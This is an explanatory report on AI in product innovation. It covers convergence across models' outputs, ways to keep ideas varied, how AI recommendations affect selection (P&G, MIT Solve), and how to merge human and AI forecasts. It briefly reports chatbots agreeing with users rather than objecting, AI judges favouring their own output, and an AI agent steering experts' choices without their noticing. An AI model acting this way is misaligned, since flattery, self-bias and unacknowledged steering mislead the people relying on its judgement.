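A newer model won't necessarily produce more varied ideas. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) gave the same open-ended prompts to 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. For prompts asking for unusual uses of everyday objects, the average distance between answers from different companies' models fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40, where 0 means identical in meaning. For a hundred real user requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to 0.32.

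*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from fifteen models in five families on 25 measures, including vocabulary, layout and meaning. Between 2024 and 2026, each model's answers to the same question became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while answers from different models became less alike on 14 of the 21 that changed significantly.

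In both studies, embeddings of whole answers showed different models converging. But when Qiu and colleagues compared answers sentence by sentence, different models had moved 9.6% further apart. The sentence method matched people's judgements of similar meaning better, with a correlation of 0.61 instead of 0.42. Asking one model repeatedly is therefore probably a worse source of variety than it was in 2024, while using several models may help a little more than before. Some of the growing difference between models is only in how they open and close replies, which won't help anyone to find a product.

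Answers from several models may still vary less than answers from several people. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) reports that in 245 of 253 pairs of models, the two models' answers were more alike than those of two people. The other eight pairs all included a very small model that had started producing nonsense.

Some of the alarm about similarity rests on weaker evidence. *Artificial Hivemind* (Liwei Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reported that when 25 models were asked for a metaphor involving time, their answers formed just two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) points out that any two answers to the same question share a topic and vocabulary. Among pairs of answers containing different ideas, 20% to 32% still passed the original paper's main threshold for similarity.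 The original paper's own pairs passed it two to three times as often, so the convergence is probably real but smaller than it looked.

When Schaeffer and colleagues gave almost the same request to 15 newer models, 80% of the 750 answers compared time to a river. Of the 37 distinct comparisons, 26 appeared only in answers that offered several metaphors instead of one. The models could produce less common ideas, but rarely did so when they gave only one metaphor.

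### Procedures that protect variety

The simplest way to protect the range of ideas is for people to write down their own before they see any from an AI. Dong and Yakura's experiment supports this, and it takes little time. Non-native speakers may do better still by writing in their own language and having AI translate at the end. Those who chose to work this way produced the most varied metaphors, though the difference was small and they may have differed from the others to begin with.

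An AI can also ask questions instead of giving answers. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people who refined their ideas by answering an AI's questions ended up with more varied ideas than they started with. Their ideas were also more varied than those of people who received a complete suggestion at once. The researchers think suggestions may do less harm in product design, where people still have to find a real need.

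When the AI does propose ideas, asking for a long list in one conversation, with each idea different from the last, works better than repeating the same question. Prompts that ask for variety still help newer models. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) found that such prompts made teaching materials from GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3.5-Flash 28% less similar, closing roughly two thirds of the gap with materials written by people. The results were still 27% more alike than the human materials, and some of the added variety was superficial, because the prompts widened the vocabulary without much changing the kinds of teaching. A list of product ideas can similarly repeat one idea, such as a smart mug, under different names.

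Giving an AI different personas produces less varied writing than asking different people. Dong and Yakura built a persona from each writer's age, education, first language and other details, and had three models write as those people. The most varied set of responses, from Claude Sonnet 4.6, was 75% as diverse as the writing of the people working without AI. Making the models' word choice more random added some variety, but at the highest setting one word in seven from GPT-4o mini was gibberish. It is probably more useful to change the problem in each prompt, for example by asking one model about people who live in one room and another about night-shift workers.

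Working in separate groups can stop one early idea from taking over. Dong and Yakura cite earlier research in which groups found better solutions when their subgroups were only partly connected. The same reasoning suggests that teams should not all consult one chatbot, since it can give them all the same idea even if they never speak to each other.

The kettle company could combine these procedures:

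1. Twelve employees each write five ideas alone.
2. They form three groups, each with a different version of the brief and a different AI model.
3. The AI questions people about their ideas, then lists others that differ from everything the group already has.
4. The groups exchange ideas only after all three have finished.

Nobody appears to have tested this combination, and it isn't always worth the trouble. A team that needs three decent ideas by Friday is well below the break-even point in the earlier example and can just ask the AI.

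### Signs that the range has narrowed

An employee can't see the narrowing from their own list, which may look varied even if everyone else's contains the same ideas. Somebody has to pool the lists and group the ideas by what they actually propose, ignoring names and wording. Schaeffer and colleagues use a measure that works well for this, the effective number of ideas:

effective number = exp(−Σ p × ln p)

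where p is the share of the pool that each kind of idea takes up. Suppose the company has twenty ideas, of which twelve are smart mugs, four are subscriptions, two are vending machines and two are flasks. The shares are 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and the effective number is 3.0. The company has paid for twenty ideas but has about as much variety as three equally common kinds would give it.

The figure is most useful for comparing pools of the same size, such as the ideas people wrote before using AI and an equal number written afterwards. If it falls from eight to three, the AI is supplying the ideas, whatever the official process is. The company can also recalculate it during a session. If another twenty ideas raise it only from 3.0 to 3.1, it is time to change the brief, the model or the people.

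## Select the candidates worth pursuing

Once the kettle company has a varied pool of ideas, somebody has to choose which one to develop. Selection accuracy is how often they choose the best idea in the pool. With five ideas, choosing at random gives an accuracy of 20%. A team with 50% accuracy does far better than chance but still develops the wrong idea in half of its projects.

### Better ideas but worse choices at Procter & Gamble

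The most detailed evidence comes from the Procter & Gamble experiment that produced the 0.37 gain reported in the previous section. Between May and July 2024, Dell'Acqua et al. had 791 employees spend a day on real problems from their own business units, such as baby care and grooming. They randomly assigned people to work alone or in pairs, with or without a chatbot built on GPT-4. Each pair combined someone from research and development with someone from the commercial side, as the company's early-stage teams do. Experts then scored the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing who had produced them or how.

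| | Proposals | Average quality, in standard deviations | Share in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, no AI | 154 | 0 | 5.8% |
| Pair, no AI | 115 | +0.24 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | 155 | +0.37 | 7.7% |
| Pair with AI | 126 | +0.39 | 15.0% |

One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. Giving AI to a pair raised average quality by another 0.15, which could be chance. For a company that launches only its best proposals, the likelihood of reaching the top tenth (last column) matters more. Pairs with AI were about two and a half times as likely as unaided individuals to reach it, and theirs was the only statistically significant gain. That gain rests on about 19 proposals against 9, and the difference between pairs with AI and pairs without it could also be chance.

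The chatbot partly substituted for a colleague. Without it, researchers working alone tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff tended to propose commercial ones, but with it the two groups' proposals looked much the same. Employees who didn't normally develop products gained 0.32 from AI and almost nothing from a human partner, although the estimate for a human partner is imprecise.

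Before writing a proposal, each person or pair had to list five ideas and choose one. AI raised the average quality of the five ideas, so it improved more than the writing. But pairs without AI chose their best idea about 50% of the time, while people with AI, whether alone or in pairs, did so about 37% of the time. Judging by the group sizes, a gap that large would turn up by chance about once in fifty experiments. This comparison wasn't one of the two main questions the researchers had registered in advance, so the result needs repeating.

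Dell'Acqua et al. suggest several explanations. Chatbots tend to agree with their users and object less than a colleague would. People who used AI reported more excitement and less frustration, which may mean that nobody was arguing with them. They may also have understood the ideas less well because they hadn't worked them out themselves. Many kept more than three quarters of the AI's sentences in their final proposals.

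The experiment didn't test any of these explanations, and one result seems to count against the first. People with AI were 9 percentage points less likely to expect their proposal to finish in the top tenth, whereas flattery that clouded their judgement would probably have made them more confident. This isn't decisive, because someone can doubt a whole proposal and still be too fond of the wrong idea. The participants may not have asked the AI to help them choose, in which case the result isn't evidence of how well an AI selects.

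The setting was also narrow: one company, one day, remote pairs who mostly didn't know each other, and a model that is now old. Limiting everyone to five ideas removed the AI's advantage in quantity. Procter & Gamble gave money to Harvard Business School's AI institute during the research, and one researcher had been a paid consultant to the company, though they say they worked independently.

### What a missed idea costs

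Suppose the quality of ideas has a standard deviation of 1. The best of five then scores 1.16 above average, and the other four, which have to balance it, score 0.29 below average. If a team finds its best idea with probability p and otherwise picks at random from the rest, the expected quality of its choice is

p × 1.16 − (1 − p) × 0.29

This gives 0.44 when p is 50% and 0.25 when p is 37%, a loss of 0.19 standard deviations. Assuming a random pick is pessimistic, because a team that misses its best idea probably takes the second best more often than the worst. If it always took the second best, which averages 0.50, the loss would be 0.09. Either loss is small enough for better ideas to outweigh it, as they did at Procter & Gamble, where the ideas people chose with AI were still better than the ones they chose without it.

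A team can gain far more by choosing well. On the first assumption, a team with 37% accuracy would gain about 0.9 standard deviations by always finding its best idea. Producing more ideas won't necessarily help, because twenty ideas are worth no more than five if the extra ideas reduce the team's accuracy from 37% to about 18%.

A second formula covers a judge who scores every idea and takes the one with the highest score. If those scores have a correlation of c with true quality, the expected quality of the choice is

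μ + σ × c × eₙ

where μ, σ and eₙ are the average, the standard deviation and the expected largest of n draws, as in the previous section. The table sets μ to 0 and σ to 1.

| Number of ideas | c = 0.3 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.93 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 1.49 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 2.01 |

A company with twenty ideas and a judge whose scores correlate 0.5 with true quality would gain more by raising that correlation to 0.8 than by collecting eighty more ideas. The easiest way to raise it is usually to add more judges and average their scores. If one rater's reliability is 0.40, that rater's scores have a correlation of √0.40, or 0.63, with those of a very large panel. For the average of five such raters, the correlation is 0.88. If the large panel is right about quality, going from one rater to five raises the expected quality of the top-rated idea out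 of twenty from 1.18 to 1.64 standard deviations above the mean.

### Screening health ventures at MIT Solve

Many organisations get too many proposals to score each one carefully, so they screen them first. MIT Solve, a platform that funds social ventures, let researchers experiment on this stage of its 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues) describes how 228 screeners decided which of 48 proposals met the standard to go forward. They made 3,002 decisions, or about 13 each. They made some of these without AI. For the rest, they saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the proposal, either on its own or with written reasons.

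Screeners who saw a recommendation from GPT-4 were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal. Including reasons made them 12 points more likely to follow the recommendation on criteria that call for opinion, but made no significant difference on factual criteria. The 72 "experts" among the screeners reacted the same way as the other 156, but this doesn't show how a specialist in global health would react, because the researchers counted anyone connected with MIT Solve as an expert, including staff and sponsors.

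Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a technology firm's summary of the newest version of the study, reports that decisions matched GPT-4's recommendation about 75% of the time among screeners who could see it and 54% among those who couldn't. If seeing the recommendation made no one switch to disagreeing with it, it changed nearly half of the decisions that would otherwise have differed from it (21 of every 46).

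Whether that was good depends on how often GPT-4 was right, which the researchers judged against the decisions of four experts. Recommendations without reasons improved the screeners' decisions, but accounts differ on whether recommendations with reasons did too. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reported that screeners did better with either kind of recommendation than without AI. The newest version of the study found an improvement only without reasons, according to *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026). Neither version found that adding reasons improved decisions more than recommendations alone did.

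The reasons did change which mistakes people made. Screeners who were shown the reasons reversed fewer of GPT-4's wrong recommendations, mainly when it wrongly advised rejection. They therefore turned down more proposals that the four experts would have kept, and let through fewer that the experts would have rejected.

An invented example shows how accuracy can hide this. Suppose GPT-4 recommends rejecting 100 proposals, of which 20 are good.

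| | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Good proposals rejected | 12 | 16 |
| Weak proposals passed | 16 | 12 |
| Total errors | 28 | 28 |
| Cost of errors | £63,200 | £82,400 |

If a good proposal is worth £5,000 and a second look at a weak one costs £200, the second group's errors cost about £19,000 more than the first group's, even though both groups are equally accurate. At these values, it is worth passing any proposal with more than about a 4% chance of being good. An early screen should therefore be lenient, but AI made this one stricter.

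The four experts' opinions were the only measure of quality in the experiment. Nobody knows which of the 48 ventures would have improved anyone's health, and the best one might have been an unconventional proposal that the experts disliked.

### Why written reasons are persuasive

A screener with many applications has little time for each. When GPT-4 gives only a verdict, the screener still has to look for reasons to accept or reject that verdict, but a well-written explanation makes this work seem already done. The researchers describe an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people feel they understand a decision because they have read a fluent account of it. But a language model writes its reasons the same way it writes its verdict, by predicting plausible text, so the reasons aren't independent evidence that the verdict is right.

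The effect was strongest where screeners had the least information to check. They can check in the application whether a venture has a prototype, but not whether its approach is promising. Okoone adds that people generally give more weight to negative information, and that rejecting something feels easier to defend than backing it.

Some screeners still check a recommendation when it comes with reasons. The researchers recorded mouse clicks and found that screeners who engaged more with a recommendation to reject on factual grounds were more likely to overrule it, particularly when it came with reasons. A specific claim may give a sceptical reader something to test, or people who already disagreed may have clicked more because they were looking for support.

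Other recent experiments also find that explanations do little for accuracy, but their results differ on how explanations affect behaviour. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), written explanations made people rely on AI predictions somewhat more without making their decisions much more accurate. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), fluent explanations raised people's confidence regardless of their content. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked people's eye movements as they decided whether to accept changes to a shift plan. Explanations drew people's attention away from the plan but did not lead them to accept more of the AI's advice.

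Berger and colleagues found that explanations may help when people learn whether they were right, which could account for some of this. Screeners rarely find out what happened to proposals they rejected, so they have little chance to learn which kinds of reasons to distrust.

People can also be unaware of how much an AI has influenced their choice. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 specialists in cause-and-effect statistics an AI agent to help them analyse data and recommend a policy. For each of four analytical decisions, the agent favoured one of two defensible options, chosen at random. The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time. When they had to justify their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

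Either option was reasonable here, so following the agent wasn't a mistake. But if twenty teams at one company consult a model with the same leaning, about seventeen will choose the same option, whereas independent teams might have split evenly. The company then loses the variety it protected when generating ideas.

### Kenyan entrepreneurs and their advice

Otis, Clarke and colleagues ran a five-month experiment with 640 business owners in Kenya, and randomly gave some a business adviser built on GPT-4. These owners had to choose among its suggestions with their own livelihoods at stake. The newest version of the paper, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no detectable average effect on revenue and profit. However, the adviser made owners who had been doing badly before the trial do nearly 10% worse, and it may have made those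 who had been doing well do over 15% better.

If the two groups were the same size, these effects would average to a gain of about 2.5%. A company that looked only at the average could easily conclude that the adviser made no difference, even though it had helped half its users and harmed the rest.

The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, so the difference seems to come from which suggestions they carried out. Suppose the adviser makes ten suggestions, of which three would each raise profit by 5% and seven would each lower it by 3%. An owner who carries out the three good ones gains 15%, while one who carries out three of the others loses 9%.

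Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2026) say in *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, a summary for managers, that weaker performers followed generic or misleading advice because they lacked the judgement to filter it out. That is plausible, but struggling owners may also have less money to act on the better suggestions, or may need something that brings in money within the week. The difference between the groups is better established than the size of the effect on either group, particularly the gain for strong performers.

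This is the reverse of what happened to the consultants in 2023, when those with the lowest starting scores gained most from GPT-4. The consultants could hand in much of what GPT-4 wrote, so the quality of its writing carried over to their work. An entrepreneur has to act on a suggestion to benefit from it, and the result depends on whether it was the right one, however well written it is. The same AI may therefore make employees' reports more similar in quality but increase the differences in how good their decisions are.

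Before giving everyone an adviser, a company could test how well its staff choose among suggestions. It could show them twenty suggestions from past projects with known results and ask each person to pick five. Those who choose poorly may need a colleague to review their choices more than they need additional suggestions.

### Whether AI can do the selecting

Two studies of business plans suggest that AI can rate ideas about as well as professionals. Felipe Csaszar, Harsh Ketkar and Hyunjin Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, used data from a start-up accelerator and a start-up competition, and found that language models could evaluate strategies about as well as investors. Anil Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Evaluating Strategic Decisions*, had several AI models rank business models. Single AI evaluations were often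 inconsistent and biased, but combining many of them produced rankings that tended to resemble those of human experts.

Combining several AI ratings costs almost nothing, so a company that uses AI to rate candidates should never rely on a single rating. Averaging reduces random variation but leaves any preference that all the ratings share. Both studies also measured the AI ratings against human evaluations. AI ratings that match investors' judgements will repeat investors' mistakes, and investors turn down many companies that later succeed.

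Dell'Acqua et al. repeated their analyses with AI ratings in place of the experts' scores and got consistent results. That makes AI ratings useful for comparing processes, as the kettle company's panel would do. It doesn't show that an AI can pick the best proposal, because errors on individual proposals largely cancel out in an average of more than a hundred, but a single error can cause the best idea to be rejected.

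AI has become good at criticising work, which is part of selecting it. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) describes a Harvard working paper in which an AI judge and former journal editors both preferred AI reviews of unpublished research to reviews by well-paid experts in the large majority of comparisons. The judge was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the reviewer was Anthropic's Claude, according to *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (EconoTimes, 2026). The editors' agreement makes it unlikely that the AI judge simply liked AI writing. But the experiment tested feedback for improving a draft, not decisions about what to publish, which also require judging which papers matter.

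Language models that act as judges also tend to favour their own output, which can skew selection from a pool of human and AI ideas. Suppose the best human idea deserves 7.5 out of 10 and the AI judge's own best idea deserves 7.2. If the judge adds half a point to its own work, it will score its idea 7.7 and choose it over the better human one. Repeating the rating will not correct this, because the judge adds the same half point each time.

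A company can test whether its AI judge favors ideas written by AI. The company collects twenty pairs of ideas, each with one by staff and one by AI that a blind panel rated equally, and asks the judge to choose one from each pair. An impartial judge would choose about ten of the AI's ideas, and would choose fifteen or more only about 2% of the time. Putting all the ideas into one format first, and using a judge from a different developer than the model that wrote them, may reduce any bias. The company can repeat the test with these changes to see whether they help.

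Models scored near chance on Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, where they chose between research proposals, which is another reason not to let an AI make the final choice. Using an AI to draw up a shortlist is safer, because people can still reject what it includes.

### Arranging the choice and spotting a bad one

To be cautious, the kettle company could have three employees score every idea separately before they see any AI rating. A model that produced none of the ideas would then score them several times, in a different order each time. Any idea that either the staff or the AI put near the top would go on the shortlist.

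This last rule protects good ideas from early rejection. If the staff would shortlist the best idea 60% of the time and the AI 50%, and their errors are independent, at least one of them will include it 80% of the time (1 − 0.4 × 0.5). Requiring both to choose it would keep it only 30% of the time. Accepting either's choices can double the length of the shortlist, but that is worthwhile when reading an idea takes ten minutes and launching the wrong one takes a year.

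For each idea on the shortlist, the AI can then write the best case for it and the best case against it. Okoone reports that the MIT Solve researchers propose testing such two-sided explanations, along with statements of how uncertain the AI is. *Quality Without Usefulness* probably supports putting any warning before the explanation, where good prose is less likely to soften it.

Some signs of poor selection are easy to count. If the share of ideas that staff reject jumps when they start seeing AI recommendations, as it did at MIT Solve, the AI has made them stricter, and the company should check whether it wanted that. If AI wrote half the pool but nearly all of the shortlist, a blind panel should compare some of the shortlisted AI ideas with rejected human ones. If people defend their choice in phrases that also appear in the AI's assessment, they may have adopted its judgement instead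 of forming their own.

The rejected ideas are worth searching too. If the company turned down 80, it can draw 20 at random and have a new panel read them without knowing they were rejected. Finding three good ones would suggest that there are about twelve among the 80. The pile could still contain good ideas if the panel finds none, because a sample of 20 would miss all of them about 9% of the time if eight of the 80 were good.

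## Merge a human estimate with an AI estimate

The kettle company has chosen a product to test and wants to know what share of trial customers will still use it after three months. The product manager's estimate is 40% and an AI's is 54%. A weighted average of the two can be more accurate than either, if the weights account for the size of each party's errors and how often both are wrong in the same direction.

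### Finding the best weight

Suppose the company has compared past estimates with what happened. Let h be the typical size of the person's errors, a the typical size of the AI's, and r the correlation between them. (Strictly, h and a are standard deviations, after correcting for any habit of guessing too high or too low.) When r is 0, one party's error gives no clue to the other's. When r is close to 1, both overestimate on the same cases and underestimate on the same cases. If the person's estimate has weight w and the AI's has 1 − w, the error of the average is

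√(w²h² + (1 − w)²a² + 2w(1 − w)rha)

and it is smallest when

w = (a² − rha) / (h² + a² − 2rha).

The table assumes that the manager is typically wrong by 10 percentage points and the AI by 8.

| Correlation r | Best weight on the person | Error with the best weights | Error with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39% | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| 0.5 | 29% | 7.6 | 7.8 |
| 0.8 | 0% | 8.0 | 8.5 |

When the two errors are uncorrelated, merging the estimates reduces the AI's error of 8 by nearly a quarter. At a correlation of 0.5, merging reduces it by less than half a point, and at 0.8 the company does best to ignore the manager's estimate. Equal weights work almost as well as the optimal weights at low correlations, but above about 0.58 they are worse than using the AI alone. At a correlation of 0.5, the manager's estimate of 40% gets a weight of 0.29 and the AI's estimate of 54% gets 0.71, so the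 merged estimate for the trial is 0.29 × 40 + 0.71 × 54, or about 50%.

The person's weight reaches zero when r equals a/h. If r is higher, the formula gives a negative weight, which moves the answer away from the person's estimate. A negative weight is correct in theory, but it relies on knowing r precisely, so zero is safer.

Few companies will know r precisely. If 20 past cases give a correlation of 0.5, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.77, so the best weight on the manager's estimate could be anywhere from 38% down to 6%. A rough weight does little harm, though. With these error sizes, a 30% weight on the manager's estimate keeps the error within 0.2 points of the lowest achievable across that whole range.

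The same formula works for a project's chance of success. If the forecast was 60%, the error is 40 points if the project succeeded and 60 if it failed. The correlation between the two forecasters' errors will usually be high, because an unlikely outcome makes both of them wrong.

### Counting the same evidence twice

People who merge two estimates in their heads tend to treat them as independent even when both rest on the same evidence. Economists call this correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows with an example how much independence matters. One person in a thousand has a disease. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of real cases and each wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. After a single flag, the chance of disease is only 6.5%, because healthy people far outnumber sick ones. If both flag the patient and their errors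 are independent, the chance is 83%.

But if the AI reads the same scan as the doctor and flags exactly the same patients, its flag adds no information and the chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who takes the agreement as confirmation will believe it is 83%. *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, an MIT press release published on WebWire in November 2026, mentions estate agents who value houses with AI as another group who could make this mistake.

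Amin and colleagues also work out when a person who neglects correlation is better off not seeing the AI's estimate. In their model, the answer depends on many small facts of similar value. The person has some of them and the AI has some, and the overlap λ is the share of the AI's facts that the person already has. The person knows how accurate each party is, but treats every fact behind the AI's estimate as new. The person's average squared error is then

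1/T + 2λQ/T², where T = B + P + Q.

B is the background knowledge that everyone shares, P the number of facts the person has, and Q the number the AI has. The person alone has an error of 1/(B + P), and the AI alone 1/(B + Q). The table sets B and P to 6 and λ to two thirds, and scales the errors so that background knowledge alone would give an error of 100.

| Facts the AI has | Person alone | Person with AI | AI alone | Best possible merger |
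|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (1 new) | 50.0 | 50.7 | 66.7 | 48.3 |
| 6 (2 new) | 50.0 | 48.1 | 50.0 | 45.5 |
| 9 (3 new) | 50.0 | 44.9 | 40.0 | 40.0 |

The weakest AI has three facts, one of which the person lacks. The person already knows the other two but counts them twice and ends up slightly worse off, so it is best to withhold this AI. An AI with six facts helps, and the person and AI together do better than either alone. When the AI has nine facts, it has everything the person knows, so the person only adds error.

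If the person already has less than half of the AI's facts, even a weak AI helps. In this example, if the person has more than three quarters of them, combining the two is never the best arrangement, and the company should use whichever is more accurate alone.

The last column shows what someone who allowed for the overlap could achieve with the same two estimates. Even the weak AI would then be somewhat useful, so the harm comes from how the person merges the estimates, not from the AI's estimate. These results are mathematical, and Amin and colleagues leave measuring the overlap in real professions to later work. They also assume that people never learn to merge better, which is why a sufficiently improved AI always does better alone.

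### How radiologists used AI predictions

Radiologists and an AI that reads X-rays share much of their evidence, which makes them a good test. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 professional radiologists to diagnose past patients from a pool of 324. The researchers always showed the radiologists the chest X-ray, which was the only information the AI had. They varied whether the radiologists also saw the AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, such as the treating doctor's notes and laboratory results.

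For each condition, the radiologists set a slider to the probability that the patient had it. Some assessed the same patients with and without AI, so the researchers could see how the AI changed their estimates. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When radiologists saw its predictions, the gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by about 18%, but their accuracy didn't improve on average and they worked slightly more slowly. Seeing the patient's clinical history, which the AI lacked, reduced their average error by 4%.

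The average conceals gains and losses that cancelled out. Radiologists did better with AI when it was confident that a condition was absent, and worse when its prediction was in the uncertain middle range. To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a formula to the radiologists' assessments:

log odds after seeing the AI = 0.88 × own log odds + 0.26 × the AI's evidence

Odds are the chance that the patient has the condition divided by the chance that they don't. Someone who merged the two estimates perfectly would give both terms a weight of 1 and include only the AI evidence they didn't already have. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight they should have. They also treated all of it as independent of what they had seen themselves.

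Suppose a radiologist puts the chance at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. If the AI's evidence is entirely new and should multiply those odds by four, the correct answer is 50%, but a radiologist with these weights would say about 30%. If the AI has only picked up the shadow that the radiologist already considered, the correct answer is still 20%, and 30% is too high.

Giving an AI too little weight can't by itself make someone less accurate, because they still move in the right direction, just not far enough. Neglecting the overlap between their own information and the AI's can move them the wrong way. For example, a radiologist who sees an obvious shadow might expect the AI to give a rare condition a 60% probability. A prediction of 30% should then make the radiologist less worried, but one who neglects the overlap may become more worried, because 30% is high for a rare condition. The researchers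 estimate that 22.5% of assessments were of this kind, and the radiologists' accuracy on them fell when they saw the AI's prediction.

The researchers then calculated who should handle each case, counting $10 for a radiologist's time. For the condition they analysed in most detail, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If a miss is extremely costly, radiologists should take part in about half of the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. Few cases should go to a radiologist who sees the prediction, because where the AI helped radiologists, it usually did even better alone. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, had already argued for separate roles in an editorial with the physician Eric Topol, published in the journal of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025).

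This is strong evidence about how these radiologists combined their own estimates with the AI's, but the advice to keep the two separate depends on radiologists continuing to combine them badly. If they combined them correctly, many more cases would go to a radiologist with AI. Even in the experiment, 48% of the radiologists did better with AI than without it. The researchers suggest studying whether training would help and leave open whether their conclusion applies to generative AI.

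### What carries over to a new problem

The rule for dividing up X-rays doesn't carry over to a new problem. Agarwal and colleagues could learn from about 42,000 assessments when the AI was better than a radiologist, but the kettle company has had too few launches to learn when to trust its AI on the next one.

The two mistakes probably carry over, since earlier experiments found both in people who were not reading X-rays. Double counting may be more common with a language model, because staff often paste in their own briefing before they ask for a forecast. If the briefing describes test customers as delighted, an optimistic forecast from the AI partly reflects the manager's own view. But people may have more private knowledge of a new problem than radiologists have of an X-ray. For example, a manager may have watched customers struggle with the prototype, which is information comparable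 to a patient's clinical history.

The company can partly make up for its missing record with small questions that it can check soon, such as how many people will sign up in the first week of the trial or what the mould will cost. Thirty such questions could give rough values for h, a and r within a few months, if the company expresses the errors as percentages. The values for a whole launch may differ, but these estimates are better than guesses.

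### Letting a rule do the merging

Merging can also work when a formula does it, as the radiology data show. Agarwal and colleagues took assessments that radiologists had made without AI and used a standard statistical method to find the best way to weight them against the AI's predictions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the AI alone scored 0.85 and the merged predictions scored 0.88, better than 86% of the radiologists. The merged score may be slightly too high because the researchers fitted the weights to the same cases they scored. Still, radiologists who combined the two sources themselves gained nothing on average.

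A fitted formula avoids both of the radiologists' mistakes. It weights the AI's estimate according to the AI's past accuracy. If the human and AI estimates mostly repeat each other, the weights shrink so that shared evidence counts only once.

Nikolas Zöller and colleagues found larger benefits in a 2025 study of medical diagnosis, which Science of Intelligence's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* summarises. They used more than 2,100 written case descriptions with known diagnoses and over 40,000 answers from medical professionals and five language models. They combined these answers into simulated groups of people, of AI models, and of both. Groups of AI models outperformed 85% of the individual professionals. Mixed groups did best, and adding even one AI model to a group of people improved the result substantially. When the AI models failed, people often knew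 the correct diagnosis.

The open-ended question probably helped, because wrong answers are less likely to match when there are many possible answers. Suppose two doctors are each right 60% of the time and an AI 70%, with independent errors. The group takes any answer that at least two of them share, and otherwise takes the AI's. If wrong answers never match, the group is right 81% of the time. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong members always give the same answer, so the group is right only 70% of the time, no better than the AI alone. A company that asks "What is most likely to make this launch fail?" may therefore learn more from agreement than one that asks "Will it fail?"

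In these groups, no doctor had to decide how far to trust an AI. The people and models also made different kinds of mistakes, which kept the correlation between their errors low. But the researchers used written case descriptions rather than patients, and tested only diagnosis, not treatment.

Confidence can also set the weights for each case. Suppose a yes-or-no question starts at even odds. A person is 60% sure of yes, which is odds of 1.5 to 1, and an AI is 90% sure of no, which is 9 to 1. If their evidence is independent, dividing 9 by 1.5 gives odds of 6 to 1 for no, or 86%. Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2022) merged people's and classifiers' image labels with a statistical model that used the confidence of both, and the merged labels were more accurate. Weighting by confidence works only if people who are 90% sure are right about 90% of the time. The simple version of the rule also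 assumes independence, so it would double-count shared evidence just as the radiologists did, and a company should check the correlation before using it.

### When an ensemble can work

An ensemble is a group whose members all answer the same question separately before someone combines their answers. Choudhary, Marchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Ensembles*, argue that people and AI can form a useful one even if neither is very accurate. Both must do better than chance, and they must make different errors, either because they have different information or because they process it differently. They explain the benefit with an identity for simple averages:

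squared error of the average = average squared error − diversity

Diversity is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average. Suppose the true share of customers is 50%, the person estimates 44% and the AI estimates 58%. Their squared errors are 36 and 64, which average 50. Their average estimate is 51%, so diversity is 49, and subtracting it from 50 gives the average estimate's squared error of 1. If the person had estimated 56% instead, the individual squared errors would be the same, but diversity would be only 1 and the average estimate would be off by 7 points. The average estimate's squared error is never larger than the average of the individual squared errors, but it is smaller than the best individual's only when the errors cancel enough.

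The most accurate person therefore isn't always the best partner for an AI. Suppose the AI's typical error is 8. With the best weights, adding an expert whose typical error is 10 and whose errors have a correlation of 0.7 with the AI's reduces the merged error only to 7.9. Adding a colleague with an error of 12 and a correlation of 0.2 instead reduces it to 7.2. The company might do better to ask someone from customer service than another analyst who reads the same reports as the AI.

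Choudhary and colleagues recommend that the human and the AI each answer without seeing the other's answer, and that a third person combine the two answers by a rule. The company can easily abandon this arrangement because it has a record of how each would have done alone. Their paper is theoretical and reports no experiment with people and AI. They cite a 2001 finding by Scott Armstrong that combining forecasts reduced error by 12.5% on average, though those forecasts didn't come from human-AI pairs.

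The theory has limits that matter for the kettle company. Choudhary and colleagues list new-product sales forecasts and rare strategic decisions, such as entering a new market, among the cases where an AI lacks enough data to beat chance. But they deliberately left out generative AI. A language model can draw on what it has learned about thousands of other companies, so it may beat chance even without data on similar launches at the kettle company.

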